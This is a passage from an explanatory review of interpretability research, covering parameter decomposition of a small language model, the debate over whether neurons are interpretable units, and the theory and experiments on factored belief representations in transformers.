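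This version took a lot of compute to run and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced one that needed less compute and was better at recovering the known mechanisms of toy networks. Other researchers have used it to find induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, in a small transformer trained on exactly that task. The designers of these networks knew that there were parts to find, so success on them shows only that the method can find real parts when they exist.

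*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest version, which divides each weight matrix into subcomponents of the form u vᵀ. Each subcomponent measures how far the activations point along direction v and writes the result along direction u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for overlapping computations.

At each position in a text, a second network estimates the causal importance of every subcomponent, from 0 to 1. During training, the strength of each subcomponent can take any value between its estimated importance and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 therefore stays fully on, and one with an importance of 0 can be set anywhere from off to fully on. If the estimates are right, none of these settings should change the model's predictions.

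Switching off all the subcomponents judged unimportant at once would be simpler, but two that push the output in opposite directions could both look unnecessary because removing them together leaves the output unchanged. Removing only one of them would show that the output depends on it.

The total loss has five terms:

L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_stochastic + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_Δ.

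The first two penalise changes in the model's predictions. The stochastic term sets the strengths at random, while the adversarial term searches for the settings that do the most damage. The last term penalises the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. The remaining two, averaged over N text positions, are

L_importance = (1/N) Σ_t Σ_c g_tc^p

L_frequency = (1/N) Σ_t Σ_c g_tc^p log₂(1 + Σ_t′ g_t′c^p),

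where g_tc is the importance of subcomponent c at position t, and p is a positive constant. L_importance rewards explanations that use few subcomponents at each position, and L_frequency discourages merging unrelated ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the need for L_frequency with a toy network that fits 64 circuits into layers of 21 neurons. Only one circuit is active at a time. The circuits come in groups of eight, and a single subcomponent could represent a whole group. Suppose a batch of text uses each circuit in one group exactly once. Ignoring the factor 1/N, L_importance is 8 whether the circuits are merged or separate, but L_frequency is about 25 (8 × log₂9) for one merged subcomponent and 8 (8 × log₂2) for eight separate ones.

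### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights. It is the largest language model anyone has fully decomposed this way, though they left out the embedding matrices, which hold more than half of the weights. They found nearly 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one position.

To test the result, they measured how well the model predicted text when they kept only some of the subcomponents. They also looked up how much of the original training it took to reach the same loss.

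| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Training needed for the same loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All | 2.72 | 82 |
| Important ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27 |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12 |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8 |

Keeping only the important subcomponents therefore gives a model about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training, so this explanation misses much of what the original learned later. The result is still respectable for such methods. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a figure of 10 per cent for GPT-4 after a sparse autoencoder replaced a single layer, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

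Many of the subcomponents have roles that people can describe. In the second layer, one responds to "it" and another to coordinating conjunctions such as "and" or "but". Subcomponents can also span several attention heads. Several heads in that layer attend to the previous word, and removing one subcomponent that spans all of them greatly reduced attention to recent words, while removing others had little effect. This suggests that the heads do not attend to the previous word independently.

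When the researchers repeated the search with between half and four times as many subcomponents available, it always used between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the number of features found by transcoders, which approximate a layer's computation with a separate network, grew roughly in proportion to the number available. The stable count makes it less likely that the number of subcomponents is an arbitrary result of how many the method has room for.

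The decomposition does less well by its own strictest standard, which is that the supposedly unimportant subcomponents should be removable in any combination. When an adversary searched for a harmful combination, the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness might not be desirable, but the test shows that removing some combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents changes the predictions a great deal. They also saw signs that some subcomponents perform two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activations point along v or in the opposite direction.

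The method also assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, so finding sparse parts doesn't confirm it. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several kinds of interpretability method give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. As with masks, running the method on an untrained copy of the model would be a useful control.

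### Why neurons seemed to be the wrong parts

Clustering and decomposition matter more if single neurons are not the parts researchers want. Many researchers concluded that they are not, because neurons often respond to seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition became the leading explanation for such neurons.

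Suppose a layer has two neurons but needs to represent five features. It could represent them as directions spaced 72 degrees apart. When only one feature is active, with strength 1, measuring along its own direction gives 1, along the two neighbouring directions gives cos 72° = 0.31, and along the other two gives cos 144° = −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from each value and then setting negative values to zero leaves 0.69 for the active feature and zero for the others.

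This works as long as the features are rarely active together. If each is active independently on 1 per cent of inputs, then when one feature is active, at least one of the other four is also active only about 4 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99⁴). The network needs fewer neurons but makes occasional errors, and both neurons respond to several features. Small networks trained on artificial data do store more features than they have dimensions when those features are sparse.

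Studies of image models also suggest that examining only individual neurons can miss features. Researchers had already studied the curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1 closely, but *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors that were not visible in individual neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons in AlexNet, another image network, gave less complete and less understandable explanations than the main directions in which the activations vary. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes neurons with multiple meanings as widespread in language models.

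However, a neuron can respond to several features without superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes how this happens when features are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neurons. For example, if one neuron carries a + b and another carries a − b, both respond to both features, but two neurons are enough to represent two features without overlap. Mixed neurons are therefore not enough to show that a network has more features than neurons.

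### The case that neurons are already legible

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known examples, though he presented this as a working hypothesis. He had helped find some of those examples and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that also employs several of the researchers behind parameter decomposition.

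Part of the argument concerns InceptionV1, the image network with the missing curve detectors. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with a more modern architecture but the same size and training data, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as cars in general, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. If lack of space caused unrelated features to share neurons, there should have been more sharing in the smaller versions.

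He also reinterprets a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across neurons for dogs. He found that no later neuron recovers the car feature from those neurons, although researchers had thought the network was storing it there for that purpose.

Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. Neurons in this kind of model can activate strongly in a positive or negative direction, and he judges these two "poles" separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

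Cammarata argues that many apparently unrelated responses are extensions of an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He acknowledges that this makes the 90 per cent figure depend on how broadly one defines a job. The figure also depends on how many weak activations the auditor includes. And because he counts the positive and negative poles separately, a neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative would count as clean twice.

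The companion paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, has more systematic tests. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few of many small MLPs, the experts. They report three main results:

- **Few neurons matter at a time.** Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert activations to zero on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent.
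- **Most neurons have one main role.** They traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.
- **Short descriptions predict what neurons do.** A judge model used the descriptions to tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73 per cent of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that could be repaired. Research agents also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

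The 95 per cent figure is the least impressive of these, because a vague description is often enough to rule out random text. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, someone told that it responds to American geography could still do well. The simulation test is harder, since it requires predicting how strongly the neuron will fire on each token. But it covers only strong activations, which the researchers found are the easiest to describe and account for most of a neuron's effect. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated roles.

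Other researchers have found neurons more useful than expected. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as sparse autoencoder features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to a model's output. In at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

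### How far the results extend

Because Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats the measurement on 23 models. It allows the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and counts the neurons each model needs per token. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Model family | Sizes (billions of weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
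|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.27 to 27 | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models can do more, so they may need more neurons even if each has a single clear role. They also start with a lower loss, so a 2.9 per cent rise is a smaller absolute increase. The counts therefore don't show that neurons in large models mix several roles. But they do limit how useful interpretable neurons are, since nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one prediction.

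A small rise in loss can mean a large drop in performance. In Bushnaq and colleagues' much smaller model, a 4.8 per cent rise returned performance to its level after about a quarter of training. These figures don't transfer directly to Qwen, but they make the contribution of the weak activations harder to dismiss. The weak activations might also contain superposed features, because a feature spread over many neurons may affect each of them only slightly.

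The choice of a mixture-of-experts model may have helped too. *The Expert Strikes Back* found that neurons in experts had fewer unrelated meanings than those in ordinary MLPs, possibly because the router has already sorted the tokens, so an expert's neurons receive a narrower range of them. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't tested this on Goodfire's model, where routing depends less on which token it is. Goodfire's figure leaves out an expert that is always on. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from about 8 to 18 per cent.

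testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern, which is that the results may depend on the text used to get them. The post suggests testing prompts with new patterns that the model has to learn on the spot, as well as nonsense and attempts to bypass safety training. A description based on ordinary text might fail on these, and unusual inputs are often where people most want to know what a model will do.

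### One job, several functions

The Goodfire results seem to conflict with Saha and colleagues' finding that functions can be mixed across neurons and separable only along other directions, partly because the two groups studied different things. Saha and colleagues' clearest evidence came from small recurrent networks, and their tests on language models used axes of the residual stream, while Goodfire studied MLP neurons.

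What follows depends on the difference between a neuron's job and the functions it serves. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John", both when the model recalls the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it recalls who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron has one easily described job, but removing it could affect the model's knowledge of both software and the Bible, so it would belong to both subnetworks.

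A function can also depend on many interpretable neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of those neurons represent related concepts. This fits Li and Subramani's finding that a model mostly uses different neurons for different examples of the same task. A person could label every neuron correctly and still not know which ones a model needs for arithmetic.

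Easily described neurons are therefore evidence against the idea that networks pack unrelated features together arbitrarily, but they don't show that functions divide neatly between neurons. Researchers could test this directly by removing each of two functions from an MLP layer of a large language model in two ways, by silencing the best set of whole neurons and by removing the best subspace. If silencing neurons separated the functions as well as removing subspaces did, researchers could use neurons as the units of both description and removal. If only removing subspaces separated them, the functions would be sharing neurons, even if each neuron was easy to describe.

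## Theory: how a network can represent a world made of parts

The searches described so far look for parts in a trained network. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) instead start from the data. They work out what a network must track to predict a sequence well, and how much representational space this takes if the process that generates the sequence has several parts. They suggest that the answer may explain why Zhang and colleagues found disentangled representations in BERT's subnetworks.

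### What a predictor has to track

Shai and colleagues treat a sequence as the output of a hidden process, which moves between states and emits a token at each step. The network receives the tokens but not the states. Their smallest example has two states. In state 1, the process always emits a 1, then either stays or moves to state 2. In state 2, it either emits a 1 and stays or emits a 0 and returns to state 1. Suppose each choice is a fair coin flip.

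An observer who sees a 0 knows that the process has just returned to state 1, but one who sees a 1 can't be sure which state it is in. If the probability of state 1 was 0.8 before the process emitted a 1, the process could have stayed in state 1 (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4), moved from state 1 to state 2 (also 0.4), or stayed in state 2 (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). These probabilities add up to 0.9, so the new probability of state 1 is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.

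In general, each token x has a matrix T^(x), its transition operator. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. If the row vector η holds the current probabilities, then

η_new = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Applying this update for every token in a context gives the predictive vector, which contains everything the context reveals about the future. Two contexts with the same predictive vector give every possible continuation the same probability.

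In this example the vector is a probability distribution over hidden states, which researchers call a belief. Shai and colleagues use a more general version that can describe any distribution over sequences. A vector with d entries varies in only d − 1 dimensions, because the other entries determine the last one.

### Every combination or each part

Now suppose two of these processes run side by side, and the network sees one token for each pair of outputs: A for 00, B for 01, C for 10 and D for 11. Nothing about the token C indicates that it has two components.

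If the first part is in its state 1 with probability 0.8, the second is in its state 1 with probability 0.3, and the two beliefs are independent, the four combinations have these probabilities:

| | Second part in state 1 | Second part in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First part in state 1 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| First part in state 2 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

A joint representation tracks all four combinations, which takes three dimensions. A factored representation tracks only 0.8 and 0.3, which takes two. For N parts with d₁, …, d_N states, the joint representation needs

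d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1

dimensions and the factored one needs

(d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1).

The gap grows quickly, as it does here for parts with three states each:

| Number of parts | Joint dimensions | Factored dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 242 | 10 |
| 10 | 59,048 | 20 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | 40 |

A language model's residual stream typically has thousands of dimensions, which is too few to represent every combination of even a modest number of parts. Shai and colleagues argue that this puts large models under extreme pressure to factor, or represent the parts separately. But the lack of room rules out only the full joint representation. A network could also save space by leaving out some parts or representing only the most common combinations.

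### When separate beliefs are enough

The factored representation is sufficient if the parts are conditionally independent, meaning that once the token is known, each part's belief can be updated without reference to the others. Shai and colleagues define this as a condition on the transition operators:

T^(x) = T₁^(x) ⊗ T₂^(x) ⊗ … ⊗ T_N^(x).

The symbol ⊗ denotes the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix or vector by every entry of the next. Under this condition, the probability of any combined move is therefore the product of the probabilities of the separate moves.

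Under this condition, a belief that starts as a product stays a product. To find the new probability of a combination, the predictor multiplies the probability of each old combination by the probability of the move, then adds up the results. If both of these probabilities split into a factor for each part, so does the total:

(η₁ ⊗ η₂)(T₁ ⊗ T₂) = (η₁T₁) ⊗ (η₂T₂).

Suppose the next token is D, so both parts emitted a 1. The probability that the first part is in state 1 falls from 0.8 to 0.44, as before, and the same calculation lowers the second part's from 0.3 to 0.23. Updating all four combinations directly gives a probability of 0.10 that both parts are in state 1, which is 0.44 × 0.23.

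Conditionally independent parts can still influence each other. For example, the second part might switch states more often after the first emits a 0. Since the token reveals what the first part emitted, it also determines which matrix to use for the second. The beliefs about the two parts may then be correlated across contexts, but within any one context the joint belief is still their product. If the initial belief isn't quite a product, repeated updates generally bring it closer to one.

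For product beliefs, Shai and colleagues prove that a linear map can convert the joint representation into the factored one without losing information. In the example, the map only has to add entries: 0.24 + 0.56 = 0.8 and 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.3. Multiplying the separate beliefs recovers the original four numbers. They write the factored representation as

η₁ ⊕ η₂ ⊕ … ⊕ η_N,

where ⊕ means that each part's vector occupies its own subspace, perpendicular to the others.

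The two representations contain the same information about product beliefs but have different shapes. In the example, the factored beliefs fill a flat square, while the joint beliefs lie on a curved surface in three-dimensional space. A researcher can therefore tell them apart by counting the directions in which a network's activations vary.

The proof shows that perpendicular subspaces work, but not that they are necessary. In the earlier example, the layer whose neurons carry a + b and b also uses only two dimensions and loses no information, yet its subspaces for a and b aren't perpendicular. Perpendicularity is therefore a separate prediction that doesn't follow from using fewer dimensions.

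The dimension counts also depend on the network storing probabilities rather than their logarithms. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives conditions under which a language model's representations linearly encode the log-probabilities of underlying concepts, including that the context leaves almost no doubt about the concepts. Logarithms turn products into sums, so if a network stored log-odds and its beliefs were products, even a representation of every combination would need only as many directions as a factored one.

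### When the factored representation loses information

Noise can break conditional independence. Suppose the four probabilities in the table are correct if the last token was genuine, but there is an even chance that it was random. A random token carries no information, and suppose that all four combinations would then have a probability of 0.25. The predictor should average the two cases:

| Combination of states | Token genuine | Average with noise | Product of the new separate beliefs |
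|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.56 | 0.405 | 0.39 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.06 | 0.155 | 0.14 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.14 | 0.195 | 0.21 |

The first part now has a 0.65 probability of being in state 1, and the second part 0.40. The product is 0.26, but the correct probability that both are in state 1 is 0.245. The beliefs have become correlated because both depend on whether the token was genuine. Learning that the first part is in state 1 would make the token more likely to be genuine, which would lower the probability that the second part is in state 1 from 0.40 to about 0.38. A factored representation cannot store this correlation because it keeps only a separate belief about each part.

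Shai and colleagues measure the lost information by the total correlation, which is the relative entropy between the true belief and the product of its separate beliefs:

C = Σ p log₂(p / p_product).

The loss here is about 0.003 bits, but it can be much larger. Suppose the review reader has no idea of a film's genre or whether the reviewer liked it, then reads the word "disturbing". The word could be praise for a horror film or a complaint about a drama. If those two combinations now have probabilities of 0.4 each, and the other two 0.1 each, the separate beliefs about genre and sentiment both remain at 0.5. A factored representation would therefore not change, and would lose about 0.28 bits. So sentiment and genre can be separate properties of the world without being independent given the text.

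Small losses could still add up over a long sequence. Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, studied this problem in programs that monitor a complex system and replace their belief about its state with a simpler approximation at every step. They found conditions under which the monitored process itself shrinks old errors fast enough to keep the total error bounded indefinitely. In a monitoring task, approximation made the calculations orders of magnitude faster with little loss of accuracy. Boyen and Koller (1999) describe the approximate belief as a set of independent factors. A lossy factored representation can therefore be a good compromise, although their result doesn't show that a trained network would learn one.

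Other data come from one source or another rather than from several parts at once. Ray, Riechers and Shai, in *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, give the example of text that might come from a Reddit user or an instruction manual. The predictor has to infer which source is active and what state that source is in. For two sources with three states each, the belief covers six states and needs five dimensions. Each source has its own coordinates, but the two sets aren't independent, because evidence for one source shrinks the other's coordinates towards zero. Finding a subspace for each source therefore wouldn't show that the network tracks two things that vary separately.

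### Why the parts may be impossible to find

The examples above begin with a process already divided into parts, while a network starts with only the data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that data alone are not enough to find the parts in general. Suppose independent factors z = (z₁, …, z_d), with d of at least 2, have the density

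p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d).

There are then infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, yet

∂f_i/∂z_j ≠ 0

almost everywhere, for every i and j. In other words, changing any one of the original factors changes all of the new ones.

The simplest case has two independent factors, a and b, that both follow a standard bell curve. The mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and follow the same bell curve. One program could sample a and b and turn them into a picture. Another could sample the two mixtures, recover a and b from them, and then make the picture in the same way. Both programs produce the same distribution of pictures. A representation that separates a from b is disentangled relative to the first program but entangled relative to the second, and no number of pictures is enough to tell which program made them. The same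 argument works for other distributions, because they can be converted to bell curves, mixed and converted back.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods designed to learn disentangled representations without labels. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The researchers found no reliable way to pick out well-disentangled models without labels.

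The theorem concerns arbitrary data, so it doesn't rule out success on data with helpful structure. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that a method might naturally find the true factors rather than a mixture of them. But for this to happen, the data must have some structure that distinguishes the true factors, and the method must favour solutions with that structure.

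### How time can reveal them

Sequences can supply the missing structure. Suppose a changes slowly and b quickly, so that the correlation between each factor's current and previous values is 0.9 for a and 0.1 for b. At any single moment, the mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are still uncorrelated. But the correlation between the first mixture's current value and the second's previous value is (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4. Only the true factors are uncorrelated with each other both at each moment and across time. If both factors had a correlation of 0.9, this test would fail because the mixtures would also be uncorrelated across time.

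Independent component analysis, or ICA, is the study of how to recover independent signals from mixtures of them. In nonlinear ICA, the mixing can bend and distort the signals as well as add them together. Researchers have proved that time can make the signals recoverable even then:

- **Dependence over time.** *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) describes a method that learns to distinguish real pairs of successive observations from pairs taken at unrelated times. It can recover signals even if they all have the same distribution, as long as their dependence over time is far enough from that of a bell curve. According to *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023), each signal is then recoverable except for its scale, which may be stretched unevenly.
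- **Change over time.** *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (2016) uses signals whose distributions differ between time windows, for example by becoming more variable. In this method, the researcher divides the data into windows.
- **A hidden state.** *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (2020) removes the need for such labels by inferring an unobserved state that controls how the signals behave. This is the closest of these results to the hidden processes in Shai and colleagues' framework.

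These proofs concern particular models and training methods, and don't establish that a transformer trained to predict tokens will recover the parts. Results for ordinary supervised training are weaker. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a classifier with enough capacity recovers the underlying variables up to a linear mixture. Recovering them individually requires further conditions. A network could therefore store a + b and a − b instead of the variables a and b, so a search like Saha and colleagues' might still have to rotate the axes.

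### Testing whether a process divides into modules

*From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) starts with a complex process and gives a procedure for dividing it into simpler ones. Its building block is a transducer, which uses a hidden memory to turn a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs. Connecting transducers combines their operators through a tensor product, as in conditional independence. Each transducer may depend on the outputs of earlier ones, as long as there are no loops.

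To reverse the process, Boyd and colleagues test whether one set of variables, Y, could be the output of a module driven by another set, X. If so, past outputs can't contain information about future inputs beyond what past inputs already reveal. The measure of any violation is the acausality:

AC = Σ_t I(past Y; future X | past X).

I is the conditional mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another once a third is known. For example, the voltage of a solar-powered battery might help predict tomorrow's sunlight, but only because it reflects past sunlight, so it should add nothing once past sunlight is known. An acausality of zero means that some transducer could turn X into Y. A second measure serves the same purpose when the hidden states are known.

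The procedure removes the smallest set of variables that passes the test, then repeats the test on the rest. Boyd and colleagues illustrate it with a solar-powered Mars rover. The camera image depends on the motor commands only through the rover's position, so the procedure removes navigation first. Battery and temperature each fail the test alone, because the heater needs power and the battery's efficiency depends on temperature, but they pass together and so form one module. The weather forms another module, since the rover's commands don't affect it. Someone planning a daytime drive could then consider only navigation, while someone planning for a cold night could ignore it.

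Boyd and colleagues also prove that if connected transducers each store the minimum needed for perfect prediction, so does the combined transducer. This makes it reasonable to expect separate beliefs about each part, even when one part influences another.

The procedure needs probabilities over long histories, which can be infeasible to compute, and it can't handle feedback. When several sets of variables are equally small, the final modules can depend on which set is chosen. Boyd and colleagues haven't tested the procedure on trained models. It also starts with variables that are already separate, such as the camera image and the voltage, whereas a language model receives a single stream of tokens.

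### The factored world hypothesis

The theory shows that a factored representation is possible and compact when the parts are conditionally independent. Experiments are needed to determine whether training produces one, because a network with enough capacity could use the joint representation and predict just as well.

Shai and colleagues' factored world hypothesis proposes that transformers have an inductive bias, or built-in tendency, towards representing parts in separate, perpendicular subspaces, even when a larger representation would be more accurate. In Locatello and colleagues' terms, this tendency is the assumption about the model, and conditional independence is the assumption about the data.

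For five parts with three states each, the hypothesis predicts that activations will vary in about 10 dimensions instead of 242, with each part represented in its own two-dimensional subspace, perpendicular to the others. A linear map should be enough to recover the probabilities of each part's states, and the pattern should appear even in networks with ample room for all 242 dimensions. Small transformers trained on artificial data have largely matched these predictions.

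Noisy data provide a stricter test of a network's tendency to factor, because the joint representation then predicts better than the factored one, and a network that factors anyway predicts less accurately than it could. Without noise, factoring doesn't reduce accuracy, so a network might factor simply because that solution is as good as any other.

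## Experiments with networks trained on data with known parts

A researcher who builds the training data can calculate in advance what a joint representation and a factored one would look like, then check which of them a network learns. Shai and colleagues tested the factored world hypothesis this way in 2026, using data that combined five processes. The experiments extended *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024), which found that transformers trained on data with a single hidden process linearly encode beliefs about the state of that process.

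### Five processes in one stream of tokens

Three of the processes are Mess3 processes, which have three states. At each step, a Mess3 process stays in its state with probability 0.7 or moves to one of the other two, each with probability 0.15. It then emits 0, 1 or 2, matching the new state with probability 0.6 and taking each of the other values with probability 0.2. The remaining two processes are Bloch Walks, which emit a number from 0 to 3. No ordinary process with a finite number of hidden states can generate a Bloch Walk, but its predictive vector still has only three entries. Tracking any one of the five processes therefore takes two dimensions.

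Each token stands for one combination of the five outputs. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations, and a start token brings the vocabulary to 433. In one possible numbering, the outputs 2, 0, 1, 3 and 0 become token 92, and changing only the last output to 1 gives token 200. The transformer receives only these numbers, so it has to learn from the sequences that tokens 92 and 200 share four outputs.

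The main network had four layers and a residual stream with 120 dimensions. Shai and colleagues trained it to predict the next token in sequences of eight tokens, then used principal component analysis to count the dimensions in use after its last layer. This method finds the direction in which activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The count is the number of these directions needed to account for 95 per cent of the variance.

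A joint representation of these processes varies in 242 dimensions, though 135 are enough to capture 95 per cent of the variance. A factored representation needs only 10. The untrained network used about 100 dimensions. During training, the number fell below 10, then rose and settled at 11.

That rules out the full joint representation, but a residual stream of 120 dimensions was too small to hold it anyway. Networks with 480 dimensions are a fairer test because the joint representation would fit, and they also learned something close to the factored one. Sequences of 33 or 101 tokens gave similar results.

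A linear map could also recover the belief about each part from the activations. This is weaker evidence, because a linear map can also extract separate beliefs from a joint representation, and sometimes even from an untrained network. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on a process with four hidden states. Where the tokens gave the clearest evidence about the state, the recovered beliefs had an average KL divergence from the correct ones of 0.029 for trained networks and 0.032 for untrained ones. A map that used only the last four tokens did slightly better than either, at 0.027. In Shai and colleagues' networks, however, the error kept falling during training, and the properties of an untrained network can't explain the drop from 100 dimensions to 11.

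### Whether each part has its own subspace

Eleven dimensions could hold five separate parts or a blend of them. To find out which, Shai and colleagues generated sequences in which one part's outputs varied while the other four parts' outputs stayed fixed. For each set of fixed outputs, they subtracted the average activation, which left only the variation due to the chosen part. They combined the results from many such sets, counted the dimensions that the part used, and then did the same for the other four parts.

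If the five subspaces share no directions, their dimension counts should add up to the count for all the activations together. In the untrained network, the sum was far larger than the combined count. After training, the sum was 14 and the combined count was 12, so the subspaces were almost separate. The sum exceeded 10 because two of the parts spread into as many as four dimensions each.

Counts like these can't establish that the subspaces are perpendicular, so Shai and colleagues also measured the angles θ_i between each pair:

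overlap = (1/d) Σ cos²θ_i,

where d is the number of dimensions in the smaller subspace. Perpendicular subspaces score 0, identical ones score 1, and two directions 45 degrees apart score 0.5. Training greatly reduced the overlap for all ten pairs of parts, but only in the two directions along which each part varied most. Since those two directions carry most of the information about the part's belief, this is good evidence for the predicted arrangement.

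The separation begins before the first layer, in the token embeddings. After training, these varied appreciably in only about 12 dimensions, the number needed to record the five outputs separately (two for each part with three possible outputs, and three for each part with four). Different dimensions separated the tokens by the outputs of different parts. The network had therefore learned which tokens shared outputs, although it could not have inferred this from how the tokens were numbered.

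Saha and colleagues changed subspaces in recurrent networks to measure the effect on predictions, but none of these tests did so. X did make such changes in the networks with one hidden process, by swapping activations between sequences. When tokens gave clear evidence about the state, swapping in an activation from a different state changed the output much more than swapping in one from the same state, with a difference in KL divergence of 0.227. When tokens revealed little, the difference was 0.002. An equivalent test in the five-part network would replace the belief about one part and check whether the predictions for the other four stayed the same.

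### Dependent parts and noisy tokens

In another experiment, the five processes formed a chain, with each one's output affecting how the next behaved. For example, the second process followed one of three versions of Mess3, depending on whether the first had emitted 0, 1 or 2. The parts were still conditionally independent, so a factored representation lost no information, and the network settled at 10 dimensions. Varying one part at a time doesn't work here, because changing one part's outputs also alters the parts after it. The evidence for factoring therefore comes from the dimension count and from linear maps that recover each part's belief.

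Shai and colleagues then broke conditional independence by replacing some tokens with random ones, as in the noisy example in the previous section. On this data, a factored representation predicts less accurately than a joint one.

The noise level, which is the probability of replacement, ranged from 0.1 to 50 per cent. At every level, the networks' representations first shrank to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With up to 5 per cent noise, they stayed close to the factored representation. With 10 per cent or more, they gradually spread into more dimensions, and spread further at higher noise levels. Even with 50 per cent noise, the final distribution of variance was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

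Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers tend to learn factored representations and lose them only under sustained training pressure to predict better. They don't report how much less accurate predictions are during the factored stage at each noise level, so it's hard to say how strong that pressure was.

They also trained two kinds of recurrent network, standard RNNs and LSTMs, on the five independent processes. These results were weaker:

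| Representation or network | Dimensions for 95% of variance |
|---|---|
| Factored representation (calculated) | 10 |
| Joint representation (calculated) | 135 |
| Transformer before training | about 100 |
| Transformer, independent parts | 11 |
| Transformer, chain of dependent parts | 10 |
| RNN with 32 units | about 10 |
| RNN with 64 units | about 16 |

An LSTM with 32 units behaved like an RNN about twice its size. An RNN with 256 units was large enough to hold the joint representation, but its variance was still distributed more as it would be in the factored one. Recurrent networks therefore also seem to avoid the joint representation, but they don't compress as sharply as transformers. Shai and colleagues leave open whether this difference comes from the architecture or from how the networks train.

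### Other reasons for the same pattern

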